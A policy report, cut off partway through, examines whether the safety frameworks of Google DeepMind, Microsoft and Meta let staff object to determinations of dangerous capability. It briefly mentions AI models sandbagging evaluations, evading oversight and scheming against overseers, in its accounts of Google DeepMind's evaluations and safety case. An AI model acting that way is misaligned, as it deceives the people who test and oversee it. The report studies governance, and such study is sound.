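# Staff objection provisions in the safety frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

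## What a staff objection provision is and how to look for one

Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon each publish a safety framework, which describes how the company tests its most capable AI models for severe risks and handles the risks it finds. Employees apply the framework and can disagree about what the tests show. A staff objection provision is a written rule under which the company records, escalates, answers or discloses such disagreements. Some of the five companies offer staff a channel for reporting concerns, but none publishes a procedure for recording dissent from a formal decision about whether a model is too dangerous to release.

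### Two decisions that rest on judgment

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and one company piloted the first that September. By December 2025, twelve developers had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the frameworks clause by clause.

Most of the twelve frameworks follow the same plan. The developer names a few kinds of catastrophe that a model might help cause, usually including biological weapons and cyberattacks, and describes a capability threshold for each, which is the level of ability at which the model would need extra safeguards. Google DeepMind calls these thresholds Critical Capability Levels and Amazon calls them Critical Capability Thresholds, while Microsoft sorts models into low, medium, high and critical risk. Staff then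 test new models against the thresholds. If a model has crossed one, the company adds protections against theft and misuse and must decide whether the remaining risk, called residual risk, is tolerable.

In this report, "determination" refers to either of two formal decisions: whether the model has reached a capability threshold and, if it has, whether the residual risk is acceptable for deployment.

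Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, describes what happens before the first external release of a new frontier model. Staff normally run early warning evaluations, which are tests designed around specific threat scenarios. They also set alert thresholds meant to trigger some way below the critical level. If the assessment finds that the model has reached none of the framework's levels, the company deems its risk acceptable and the process ends there. If the model has reached a critical level for misuse, staff build and test safeguards, then write up the residual risk together with a safety case, a reasoned argument that the release is safe enough. The company can release the model only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts that assessment. A governance function is whichever person, committee or department the framework charges with approving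 or reviewing a determination.

The order of the steps matters to anyone who disagrees, because after a "no" at the first step, nobody has to write or review a safety case. If that "no" is a mistake, colleagues lose one of the later chances to catch it.

That first step leaves room for disagreement. For example, a model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if, in a set of reference scenarios, it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. No test measures that directly. An evaluator can count how many steps of a laboratory protocol a novice gets right with the model's help, but to estimate expected harm from that count, someone has to assume how many people would try, what else they would need and how often they would fail anyway. Google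 DeepMind acknowledges that its "assessments will often involve some level of subjective analysis."

The second determination is even looser. Google DeepMind's reviewers may weigh how well the safeguards work, how widely the company will release the model and how often people have attempted this kind of misuse. They can also treat the added risk from their own release as low if another company's public model is just as capable and has weaker protections. At Microsoft, the case that goes to the deciding executives includes a claim that the model's marginal benefits outweigh any residual risk. METR notes that there is no consensus on what counts as an "acceptable level" of risk. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the latest version an improvement overall but said it "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability".

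xAI is a partial exception. METR singled it out, along with the coding company Magic, for leaning heavily on numerical benchmarks. A numerical cut-off leaves less to argue about once the score is in. Somebody still chose the benchmark and the cut-off, though, and an employee might think that either was a poor choice.

The companies can hardly avoid relying on judgment while the science of testing is this young. As a result, two competent people can read the same results and reach opposite conclusions without either of them breaking the rules.

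### What the companies promised in Seoul

All five companies have publicly made a promise about how they govern these decisions. On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and "Google / Google DeepMind" among them.

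The commitments are voluntary. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in early 2025, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and to hold back a model if no safeguard could keep the risk below them. The policy archive AGORA reproduces the full text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In the sixth of its eight numbered paragraphs, companies commit to develop and keep reviewing "internal accountability and governance frameworks", and to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources.

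The paragraph does not cover what should happen when someone in one of those roles thinks a colleague has got the answer wrong. In the eighth paragraph, companies commit to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments, academics and the public take part in assessing risk, but there is no equivalent commitment about their own staff. A company can therefore keep all its Seoul commitments without having a staff objection provision, though the lack of one is still a gap in its framework.

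### An evaluator who disagrees

Suppose an evaluator at one of these companies has spent several weeks testing a new model on biology tasks and believes it has crossed the biological-weapons threshold. The responsible executive reads the same results and decides it has not, perhaps because the tasks were too easy or left out the hands-on skills whose absence stops most amateurs. Staff ran every test the framework requires, and the right person made the decision in good faith and gave reasons for it. No one has broken a rule, but the evaluator still thinks her employer is about to release a model that could help somebody build a weapon.

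The evaluator disagrees with a judgment that the framework allows the executive to make. Her objection is easy to confuse with a noncompliance report, which alleges that the company has broken its own framework, for example by skipping a required test or launching the model before the governance function had approved it. Anthropic and OpenAI both had a process for noncompliance reports in the policies that METR compared. The evaluator has no such breach to allege. If she used that process anyway, the investigator would correctly find that the company had followed every step and close the file without anyone looking at the model again.

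The evaluator might also consider whistleblowing, which means disclosing danger or illegality to someone inside or outside the company who has the power to act on it. Whistleblower protection, a legal or contractual bar on punishing employees for certain disclosures, can cover her if she does, but she would have to make a serious claim. California's law on frontier AI, for example, protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that a developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. The evaluator may believe that, but she may just as easily believe only that the executive has misread an ambiguous result and that a second group of experts should look at it before launch. Most professional disagreements are probably closer to the second kind, and an employee who can raise hers only by accusing the company of endangering the public has a good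 reason to stay quiet.

Concern-reporting channels let employees report suspected wrongdoing, danger or breach of policy, often confidentially or anonymously. A company may word its channel broadly enough to cover almost any worry about its framework, in which case the evaluator could use it. But the existence of the channel does not show that her objection would reach the people making the decision she objects to.

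### Five questions to ask of a framework

A company can provide for only some parts of this process, so it is better to check for each part separately.

1. **Can an employee object?** A "yes" requires that staff can contest a determination as such, without having to allege a violation or a crime.
2. **Does the company record the objection with the decision?** An entry in a hotline's database does not count if the people who later rely on the determination never see it.
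3. **Does the objection reach someone above the decider?** Passing a result or a concern to a more senior person or body is escalation. It is harder than it sounds here, because the decider may already sit near the top. In the frameworks that METR compared, final approval lay with executive officers or their delegates at Microsoft, a leadership team at Meta and senior leadership at Amazon, which may leave only the chief executive or the board.
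4. **Must someone answer it?** The answer needs reasons that the objector can examine. An acknowledgement of receipt is not enough.
5. **Does the company disclose outside that an objection exists?** One line in the model's published documentation would do. It need not name the employee or give away anything useful to a weapon-maker.

The second and fifth questions are the easiest to overlook, because recording or disclosing an objection does little for the employee at the time. But if the model later turns out to be more dangerous than the executive thought, the company can use the record to find out what its evaluator had noticed and why the objection was overruled, and disclosure gives outsiders a reason to ask about it.

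All five things are possible in practice, because a safety agency already does them, with a qualification about the last, publication. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, lets staff file a "differing professional opinion" against an established agency position. The directive *NRC Differing Professional Opinion Program* (NRC, 2023) sets out the steps. The employee objects in writing. A panel, normally of three people and including one from the objector's list of suggestions, reviews the objection and reports to a senior manager, who must issue a written decision with reasons. An employee who is still dissatisfied can appeal to the agency's Executive Director for Operations or, in some offices, to the commissioners. The agency keeps the case file for thirty years, and if a document tied to the dispute goes to the Commission, the file goes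 with it. The objector can ask for the file to be made public, but management decides.

The procedure gives nobody a veto. The panel's recommendations do not bind the manager, and the objector must still carry out any work that follows from the final decision. Under a rule like this, the evaluator in the hypothetical case would get a panel review, a reasoned reply and a record of the objection, but the executive could still release the model. The NRC also separates this procedure from other ways of raising concerns. Allegations of misconduct go to the inspector general, the procedure does not cover anonymous submissions, and employees who use it keep a separate right to take safety concerns to Congress.

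An obvious objection to borrowing any of this is that the process is slow. The 2023 directive set a goal of 135 business days for a decision, which is more than six months, and a further 77 for an appeal. An AI company would not hold a launch that long over one employee's doubts. The agency also came to think the process was too slow, and in March 2026 it cut the target to between 11 and 21 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). It now screens each objection for its importance to safety and frees the staff who handle it from their other work. Mike King, the executive director for operations, said that many of the disputes had not been very significant for safety.

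The same overhaul covered a related procedure, called nonconcurrence, for positions that staff are still reviewing. This is the closer match for the evaluator, who would want to be heard before the release. The agency's new target for nonconcurrence is 11 to 15 business days, and two pilot cases averaged 7.5. Staff seem to file few objections even when they have a formal way to make them. Nuclear News puts the combined use of the two procedures at about ten cases a year or fewer, against thousands of agency decisions. The new targets have had little testing, and faster reviews may be less thorough, though King said they would not be.

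The number of objections can also be low because people are afraid to object. In January 2018 the NRC internally circulated a 100-page study of reprisal against staff who raise differing views. Its author, Renee Pedersen, had managed the dissent procedures for many years. In *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, Lochbaum (2018) took the study as evidence that the agency had a problem despite its written procedures. The NRC cited the study among its reasons for revising the directive in 2023, and the revised text warns that managers or colleagues who retaliate against an objector may face discipline.

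## Google DeepMind: the safety councils and the path of a decision

Google DeepMind has not published a procedure like the NRC's. It does describe the steps in its decisions, and an employee who disagrees would have more opportunity to object at some steps than at others.

### Whether to run the tests

Google DeepMind commits to a critical capability assessment, a full round of testing against its thresholds, before the first external release of a new frontier model. Updated versions first get a lighter check, in which staff look at characteristics such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks, and may rerun simplified forms of the dangerous-capability tests. The full assessment follows only if the update is meaningfully more capable and the company believes the gain could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

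Staff can disagree at this step about whether a change is material. Suppose an updated model scores only slightly higher on general benchmarks, but the evaluator from the earlier example has noticed that it is now much better at working out why a laboratory procedure failed. If her colleagues decide the change is immaterial, they will not run the full biology tests, and she will have no new results on which to base an objection.

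The company may also skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a small number of trusted testers. The governance function must then find the residual risk acceptable, and a safety case must support that finding if the model has reached a critical level.

Google DeepMind once had something closer to a timetable for testing. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) set the aim of testing models each time their effective compute (a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more hardware) grew sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. This was only an aim, but an employee could have checked it against a calendar. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) instead stated an intention to test the company's most powerful models "regularly". The current rule for new models is firm again. For updates, though, an employee who thinks the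 company wrongly skipped a test will usually be disputing a judgment, and will find it hard to show that anyone broke a rule.

### Whether the model has reached a threshold

Since version 3.1, the assessment has had three possible outcomes, because Google DeepMind has added tracked capability levels below the critical ones. These are for models that could contribute to harm it considers significant but not severe. One level covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the other covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to work out the details of its own deployment and get around basic oversight. If a model reaches a tracked level, staff must assess the residual risk and the governance function must accept it before an external release, but nobody has to write a safety case.

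This helps the evaluator a little, because some review still takes place if the executive thinks the model falls short of the critical level for biology but agrees that it has reached the tracked one. But the evaluator may struggle to argue for the critical level. The two definitions differ mainly in the words "significant" and "severe", and *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out that the company does not explain how to tell them apart in practice.

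If the executive decides that the model has reached neither level, the framework does not require anyone else to approve that conclusion. Google DeepMind mostly writes "we assess" at this stage. It gives the governance function three jobs: allowing low-risk releases without a full assessment, accepting the residual risk of models that have reached a level, and reviewing material changes to safety cases after release. None of these covers the mistake the evaluator is worried about, which is wrongly concluding that a fully tested model has reached neither level.

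Alert thresholds should make such a mistake less likely. When a model reaches one, staff estimate how close it is to the critical level, consulting internal and external experts "as needed", and draw up a response plan. Most plans focus on extra safeguards. But if the company judges that the risk is still acceptable and the model is far from the critical level, the plan may include changing the alert threshold.

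There can be good reasons to move the warning threshold, since a warning that harmless models trigger is not much use. But an evaluator who raised a warning she thought was right would see it differently, because her employer would have responded by changing when the next warning is triggered. In version 3.1, the company does not say who has to approve a plan to move the threshold.

### Whether to accept the remaining risk

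The governance function mainly acts after a model has reached a level and staff have built and tested the safeguards. For misuse risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, Google DeepMind requires the function's approval only for external releases. The company considers background checks, access restrictions and similar controls sufficient against misuse by its own employees. An evaluator worried about colleagues using a model that could help make biological weapons would therefore have no approval step to contest.

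For models that could speed up AI research or undermine human control, the governance function must also approve high-risk internal deployments, in which employees use the model for work that could enable a severe threat, such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research. In version 3.0, this rule covered "large scale" internal deployments instead. Risk is arguably a better test than scale, but people can more easily disagree about how risky a deployment is.

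An evaluator whose objection is overruled before launch may get another chance afterwards. Staff can revise the residual risk assessment and the safety case in light of monitoring and incidents, and material changes to a safety case go back to the governance function. If reports of misuse supported her objection, someone would have to reassess the risk. However, the company does not mention staff requests as a reason to reopen a safety case, and there might be no safety case to reopen if it had decided that the model was below the critical level.

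It is still unclear who the governance function is. In the three-sentence governance section of version 3.1, Google DeepMind calls its internal structure well established and comprehensive, says it has allocated responsibilities across all levels of the organization, and mentions "legal, compliance, and safety reviews with escalation procedures to ensure appropriate oversight". The section names no committee or decision-maker and gives no route for an employee who disagrees.

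The phrase "escalation procedures" is the closest the framework comes to a staff objection provision. It could mean that an evaluator can take a dispute to someone more senior, or just as easily that reviewers pass the riskiest launches upward, whatever the evaluators think of them. The three-page glossary covers alert thresholds, safety cases and several kinds of deployment, but has no entry for escalation or the governance function.

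*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the AI policy research group GovAI writing in a personal capacity, called for more substance in this section. It listed "who can block a deployment, or what happens when internal teams disagree" among the missing details. Google does not appear to have replied in public. The commentary also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a separate document to meet their obligations under California's AI law and the EU's rules, and that Google DeepMind apparently has not. It tentatively welcomes this, since a second document seemed unnecessary. However, this leaves no companion text in which the company might have explained the procedure.

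### The named councils

The framework was once more specific about who decides, though only for about seven months.

In version 1.0, Google DeepMind named no committee. If a model reached the evaluation thresholds before the right safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or add other protocols such as more precise tests, but the framework did not say who would make that decision. The company was still "exploring" internal policies on alerting "relevant stakeholder bodies" when a model reached a threshold.

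Version 2.0 of the framework, published in February 2025, introduced the councils by name. It required corporate governance bodies to review and approve the response plan once a model reached an alert threshold, and gave three examples: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental tasks), Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. A response plan could include halting deployment or further development until adequate safeguards were in place, so the bodies that approved the plans had at least a share in the power to hold a model back. The AGI Safety Council was also to review periodically how the company was carrying out the framework.

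Even then, an employee could not have worked out which council would rule on her model, because the company introduced the three names with "such as" and joined them with "and/or". It treated general release as a separate decision, which first required an "appropriate corporate governance body" to find the safety case adequate. Google DeepMind (2025) used the same phrase for that body when it announced the new version.

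In September 2025, Google DeepMind dropped the governance section, which had named the councils, from version 3.0 of its framework. It also dropped the requirement that a governance body approve response plans, and the AGI Safety Council's periodic review. Safety cases still need approval, now from "the appropriate governance function", and unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review each yearly update of the framework. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), which announced the new version, explains the new risk categories and the extension of safety case reviews to large internal deployments. It does not mention the councils, although Helen King, who co-wrote it, co-chairs one of them.

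The governance section returned in version 3.1 without the names. This time the company added a short note to the September post instead of issuing a separate announcement. In the note, Flynn and colleagues mention the tracked levels and the fuller account of risk management, but not governance.

| Version | Who approves the response to an early warning | Who approves release at a critical level | Councils named |
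|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | Not stated | Not stated | None |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" | "The appropriate corporate governance body" | Three, as examples |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | Not stated | "The appropriate governance function" | None |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Not stated | "The appropriate governance function" | None |

Version 3.1 was still the latest on Google DeepMind's list in July 2026. The company's October report on its Gemini 4 Argon model uses the tracked levels introduced in version 3.1, and there is no sign of a newer framework issued around the Gemini 4 releases.

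Google DeepMind may have taken the names out to avoid republishing the framework each time a committee merged or changed its title. It was still describing two of the councils on its website in March 2026. But version 3.1 has no equivalent of the sentence in version 2.0 that managers would have broken by carrying out a response plan that no governance body had approved. Under version 2.0, an employee could have cited that sentence in a noncompliance report.

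### What the councils and forums do

The Responsibility and Safety Council is the older of the two councils on the website. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and vice president for responsibility Helen King co-chair the council. It evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, a general statement of how Google intends to develop AI, and advises research and product teams. Its remit is much wider than catastrophic risk. The company does not say on that page whether the council can stop a release.

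Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company and its chief AGI scientist, leads the AGI Safety Council, which focuses on extreme risk from future powerful systems. In April 2025, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), which Legg co-wrote, described the council as analyzing risks and best practices and "making recommendations on safety measures". Version 2.0 of the framework, then in force, listed the council among the bodies that could approve a response plan. Perhaps the council mostly advises and occasionally approves. The difference matters to an employee with an objection, because an advisory council could agree with her entirely and the launch could still go ahead.

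The Google Trust & Compliance Council's place in the corporate structure is less clear. Its name suggests that it belongs to the parent company, but Google DeepMind does not mention it on its responsibility page, and the framework never set out its members or remit.

Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026), a yearly account of its work on responsible AI, gives the clearest statement of who decides. It mentions a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind "which approves model releases". This forum is the best candidate for the "appropriate governance function", though Google does not connect the two in the report, and the framework, published two months later, does not mention the forum. The GovAI commentary notes that the company now calls itself "Google" in the framework, where earlier versions had "Google DeepMind". The governance function could therefore be at either level, or vary with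 the risk.

If the forum does review every model launch, the evaluator is better off than the framework alone would suggest, because even a model that reached no threshold would come before a group that can approve it and so presumably refuse it. She cannot learn from the report who sits on the forum, whether evaluators attend, or whether members see the test results or only a manager's summary.

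In the same report, Google also describes the AGI Futures Council, made up of members of Google's senior management and of the board of directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The directors' membership makes it the most senior of the five groups. The council offers "perspectives and recommendations" to the board and management on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI, including safety priorities, scientific moonshots and international standards. Google does not describe it as reviewing individual launches or hearing appeals, though its seniority would in principle make it a good place to take a dispute that Google DeepMind's own leaders had settled.

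Google has not published a full list of members, a voting rule or minutes for any of the five, and it has not said what happens to a minority view. The voting rule would matter to a lone objector. If a group works by consensus, one doubtful member can hold up a launch until the others have dealt with her point, but if the chair decides after hearing the discussion, the chair alone can overrule her. The evaluator may not be a member at all, and would then need someone in the room who is willing to make her argument. The NRC deals with this problem by letting the objector suggest people for the panel.

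### Safety reports on Gemini models

Google publishes reports on how it tested its main models, and these would be the natural place to record any disagreement among evaluators or reviewers. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind explains that it concentrated on the areas of severe risk that "our internal experts judged to be least remote". That wording does not show whether the experts all agreed or whether some wanted to include another area.

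Google is evidently willing to limit a launch on safety grounds. On 30 September 2026 it announced that, for the time being, it would give only a restricted group access to Gemini 4 Argon, then its most powerful model, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

A limited launch is also an obvious compromise between people who disagree, since an evaluator who opposed a public launch might accept a small one. The announcement would look the same whether somebody at Google argued for that compromise in September or thought that even the restricted release was a mistake.

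Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) followed in October and runs to more than ninety pages. It has separate parts on the critical and tracked levels, on tests by independent outsiders, and on whether the model noticed it was being tested and deliberately underperformed. No heading in the misuse assessments mentions disagreement inside the company. This is only weak evidence that the report records no dissent, since a sentence about it could appear under any of the headings marked "Conclusion". The report also spends several pages on the key assumptions behind its assessment of loss-of-control risk, where one line could list any that some evaluators had rejected.

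One finding in the report shows how useful such a line could be. Google DeepMind's first critical level for AI research applies when a model has helped accelerate AI progress "substantially" from historical rates. To judge this, the company may rely on information about its own progress as well as on tests. In the Argon report, Google DeepMind finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. It also finds that some components of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved.

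Both could well be right. But outsiders cannot rerun this assessment, because the evidence is the daily work of Google's own researchers. A team whose experiments now take a third of the time might see substantial acceleration where another team sees a convenient tool. Because the employees supply evidence as well as evaluate it, a summary that omits the range of their views is missing some of the evidence.

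There is some reason to think that a second reviewer would find problems in Google DeepMind's safety arguments. The company has published a safety case for the claim that its models are incapable of scheming, which means covertly working against the people who oversee them. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues examined it using Assurance 2.0, a method for assessing such arguments. They raised "substantive new concerns" that affected how much the safety case could cover. They also warned that confirmation bias and conflicting incentives can lower the quality of the argument when developers write their own safety cases.

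These outside reviewers examined a single published document, and their results show that an argument can seem complete to the people who wrote it and still have gaps that a new reader finds. An employee who had no part in writing the safety case could find such gaps months earlier and with access to the unpublished data. The results do not show that anyone inside the company had noticed the same problems and been overruled.

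### The evaluator's objection at Google DeepMind

Suppose the evaluator from the earlier example, who believes that a new model has crossed the biological-weapons threshold, works at Google DeepMind. She writes up her results and explains how she reads them. The company promises to consult other experts when needed, but it decides when that is. The responsible executive concludes that the model has reached neither the critical nor the tracked level. The Launch Review forum then approves the release, perhaps without knowing that the evaluator disagreed.

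She could try Google's company-wide channels. In its code of conduct, Google invites employees to report suspected violations of the code, company policy or the law, including through an ethics helpline, and prohibits retaliation against those who do. As with a noncompliance report, the problem is that the evaluator has no violation to report. She could still raise the matter, and a sympathetic investigator might pass it on to a safety team. Google DeepMind does not mention the helpline or any other reporting channel in version 3.1.

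As for the five questions, nothing public gives her the right to contest a determination itself. In practice she can surely argue, since researchers disagree in meetings all the time. Google DeepMind may well have good habits for handling disagreement, or even a written internal procedure, but outsiders have only the phrase about escalation to go on.

Google DeepMind has no published rule requiring it to keep her objection with the decision. The residual risk assessment and the safety case are the documents most likely to contain it, but the framework requires neither after a "no" at the first step. Her view might come up at the yearly review, when the company checks whether the framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it. Some of the sources for this review are listed, including the company's record of adherence, outside research, evaluation results and information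 from industry forums. Staff objections are not on the list, though her test results would be.

The framework gives her some hope on only one question, which is whether the objection would reach someone above the executive. Escalation procedures exist and could lead to several senior bodies, but she does not know what triggers them or whether she can do so herself. If the Launch Review forum has already approved the model, she also cannot find out from published information who could overrule it. The company has not promised her a reasoned answer at any level.

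If Google DeepMind itself assesses that a model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, it aims to share relevant information with the appropriate government authorities. This information may include evaluation results and plans for safeguards. In the evaluator's case, the executive has decided that the model is below the critical level, so the framework gives the company no reason to tell a government that one of its evaluators disagreed.

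## Microsoft and Meta: channels for reporting concerns about the framework

Unlike Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta tell employees in their frameworks that they can report concerns. Microsoft invites employees to raise any concern about its framework through its existing channels. When Meta published its current framework in April 2026, it was still developing a channel, which it intended for reports of framework breaches and serious dangers to the public. An evaluator who merely disagrees with a decision could use Microsoft's channels but might have trouble using Meta's. Neither company says that a report would delay a release or become part of the release's record.

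### How Microsoft approves a model

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, last revised in February 2026, starts with a screening stage in which staff run general benchmarks of skills such as reasoning, planning and software engineering. Microsoft treats these skills as early signs of more dangerous abilities. If a model shows frontier capabilities, staff assess it more deeply and score it low, medium, high or critical for each dangerous capability. Microsoft can release a low or medium model with ordinary safeguards. A high or critical model needs further review and protections, followed by new tests, until its score falls to medium or below. If the score can't be lowered that far, Microsoft says it will pause development and deployment.

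Whether a model has crossed Microsoft's biological-weapons threshold depends on how an evaluator interprets two phrases. A model is medium risk if it gives "some assistance" to someone with PhD-level training who is developing a known weapon, and high risk if it gives "a meaningful uplift" to someone with, for example, a general science education who is trying to develop and deliver one. Microsoft quantifies neither phrase. It prefers qualitative thresholds because they are flexible while the science is still young. It has not yet defined levels for two newer categories, loss of control and harmful manipulation, so an employee worried about those has no threshold to cite.

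The executive officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance program, or their delegates, make the final decision. They receive documentation of the model's scores before and after safeguards, and a recommendation with the case for release. Microsoft does not ask anyone to write the case against release. The officers must judge whether the people behind the recommendation made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can do. Knowing that an evaluator disagreed would help them judge this, but nobody is required to tell them.

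Microsoft does not name these officers in the framework. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), a yearly account of its AI governance, describes a Responsible AI Council led jointly by Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer. Smith and Scott may be the officers, though the officers can delegate, so someone more junior could decide on a particular model.

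One requirement comes close to providing a way to record doubts. The write-up of each evaluation must state how robust the method is, what it assumes and "any concerns about the effectiveness or validity of the evaluation." An evaluator who thinks a test was badly designed can presumably say so there, and the officers may see it with the rest of the documentation.

This statement covers the test, but in the hypothetical case the executive is the one who doubts it. The statement would therefore be a better place for the executive's reasons than for an objection to them.

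### What changed between Microsoft's two versions

The first version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) says employees "have the ability to report concerns" about the framework, its implementation and AI governance generally. They could use the company's existing channels, with protection from retaliation and the option of anonymity. In the 2026 version, all employees "are encouraged" to report such concerns. The channels and protections are the same, and Microsoft adds that its annual business conduct course reinforces the importance of speaking up. According to the transparency report, 99% of employees have completed the latest edition of that course.

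The more encouraging wording could help a hesitant employee, since it is easier to do something your employer has encouraged than something it has only allowed. But it gives employees no new rights, and Microsoft does not describe what happens after an employee makes a report.

Microsoft says in the transparency report that its 2026 changes to the framework "do not reflect shifts in operational policy." That seems fair for the reporting channels, but it is harder to reconcile with the change in when Microsoft reassesses its models. In 2025, Microsoft committed to repeating its deeper assessment of a model at least once every six months. Now it repeats that assessment only after a material change to the deployed model's risk profile, such as significant fine-tuning. Only the lighter benchmark screening still has a six-month schedule.

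Under the old rule, an evaluator who lost the argument could make her case again with fresh results from the next round of tests. Now she must first persuade colleagues that something material has changed, even though her complaint is that they misread the model to begin with. Microsoft attributes the change to emerging industry standards. It has also moved its regular discussion of how to improve the framework from every six months to at least once a year, citing regulatory obligations.

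An evaluator would also benefit from the 2026 version of Microsoft's framework. It requires the internal experts who decide whether to bring in qualified outside testers to be independent of the team that develops the model. If she persuaded them to commission a second evaluation, she would not have to rely on the developers to question their own work. Microsoft does not say that an evaluator can ask for this, but nothing in the framework prevents it.

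The framework is also subject to oversight above the officers, through independent internal audit and the board. Microsoft says its responsible AI leaders regularly engage with the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. This oversight is useful if executives are ignoring the framework. It probably helps less with a disagreement about one model, because auditors would normally check that staff followed the process, and in the hypothetical case they did.

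Microsoft also says it updated its whistleblower policy and process over the past year, "including to address AI concerns". It does not describe the new terms there, so outsiders cannot tell whether they cover professional disagreement.

### The Trusted Technology Review option

In November 2025 Microsoft added an option called "Trusted Technology Review" to its Integrity Portal, the internal site where employees already reported workplace misconduct, security problems and legal concerns. The technology news site GeekWire obtained and published the memo in which Smith announced the option. Employees select it as the type of report they are making. They can stay anonymous, and the company's standard policy against retaliation applies.

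The new option arose from a dispute over the Israeli military's use of Microsoft technology in connection with the war in Gaza, not from concerns about dangerous capabilities. Employees and activists, including a group called No Azure for Apartheid, had been protesting for months when the Guardian reported that Israeli military intelligence was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store and analyze large numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls. In September 2025 Microsoft confirmed that it had found evidence for parts of the story, and it cut off some cloud and AI services to the intelligence unit involved. In his memo, Smith presented the reporting option as one of the lessons and said the company was also strengthening its review of contracts that raise human rights questions.

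The 2025 dispute helps explain the option's scope. It was about whether a customer was using Microsoft's products in a way the company's rules forbade, and Smith asked employees to report practices they believe "may violate the company's policies" on developing and deploying technology. Someone who knew that a team had skipped a test required by the framework could easily use the option, but the evaluator has no violation to describe.

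The invitation in the framework, published three months later, is wider because it covers "concerns" and does not mention violations. Microsoft does not name the Trusted Technology Review there, but the "existing internal reporting channels" presumably include it. Employees can therefore report a disagreement, but the portal's most relevant option is for policy violations. That may not deter them, but it could lead the investigator to look for a violation when there isn't one.

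Smith promised in the memo that the company would "follow up to address this information", without saying who would do so or whether the employee would learn the outcome.

### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

Before Microsoft had a framework, one of its engineering managers, Shane Jones, raised a safety concern internally and then made it public. He found in late 2023 that he could get the image generator behind Copilot Designer to produce violent and sexualized pictures, and he reported this inside the company that December. On 6 March 2024 he published letters to Microsoft's board and to Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. He wrote that he had spent three months urging Microsoft to withdraw the product from public use until it had better safeguards, and that the company had not done so.

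Jones said Microsoft had referred him to OpenAI, whose DALL-E 3 model powered the product. When he posted an open letter on LinkedIn about the problem, Microsoft's legal department told him to take it down, and he did. He asked the Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee of Microsoft's board for an independent review of how the company handled reports of AI incidents.

Microsoft replied that it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and had recommended that Jones use its internal reporting channels. It also said it had arranged meetings with product leaders and its Office of Responsible AI to go over his reports. Within days of the letters, it began blocking some of the prompts that had produced the images.

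The two accounts differ on how well Microsoft had listened to Jones, and outsiders cannot settle that. The dispute was similar to the evaluator's. Jones thought the risk remaining after safeguards was too high for a product on general release, and the people responsible for the product disagreed. His objection did not depend on anyone having broken a rule. If Microsoft's description is right, he got a hearing, which is more than the company now promises in its framework. Microsoft did not withdraw the product, and it made some of the changes he wanted only after he had gone to a regulator and the press.

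The case is an imperfect guide to what would happen today. Microsoft has since changed its whistleblower process and added the new portal option. Offensive images are also a much smaller harm than a biological weapon, so a warning about a weapon might get faster attention. But the danger would be harder to demonstrate, because the evaluator would need people to accept her reading of test scores, whereas anyone can see the problem with a violent picture.

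### Two officials decide at Meta

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published on 7 April 2026, is the second version of its Frontier AI Framework, first issued in February 2025. Under the first version, a leadership team had the final say on releases. Meta now gives the job to two officials. The Chief AI Officer oversees all testing and safeguards. The Director of Alignment and Risk, who works under the Chief AI Officer, carries out the risk assessments and is responsible for the published reports on them.

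Meta describes the division of power between them differently in different places:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Assign the model's risk level before safeguards | The Chief AI Officer "and" the Director |
| Request more tests, require more safeguards or approve deployment | The Chief AI Officer "or" the Director |
| Deploy the model, as described under accountability | Relevant teams are consulted, and the Chief AI Officer approves |
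| Confirm an updated framework | Both |

Read literally, the second row would let the Director approve a model alone, which the third row seems to rule out. This may just be loose drafting. The most natural reading is that the Chief AI Officer makes the final decision, because the Chief AI Officer supervises the Director.

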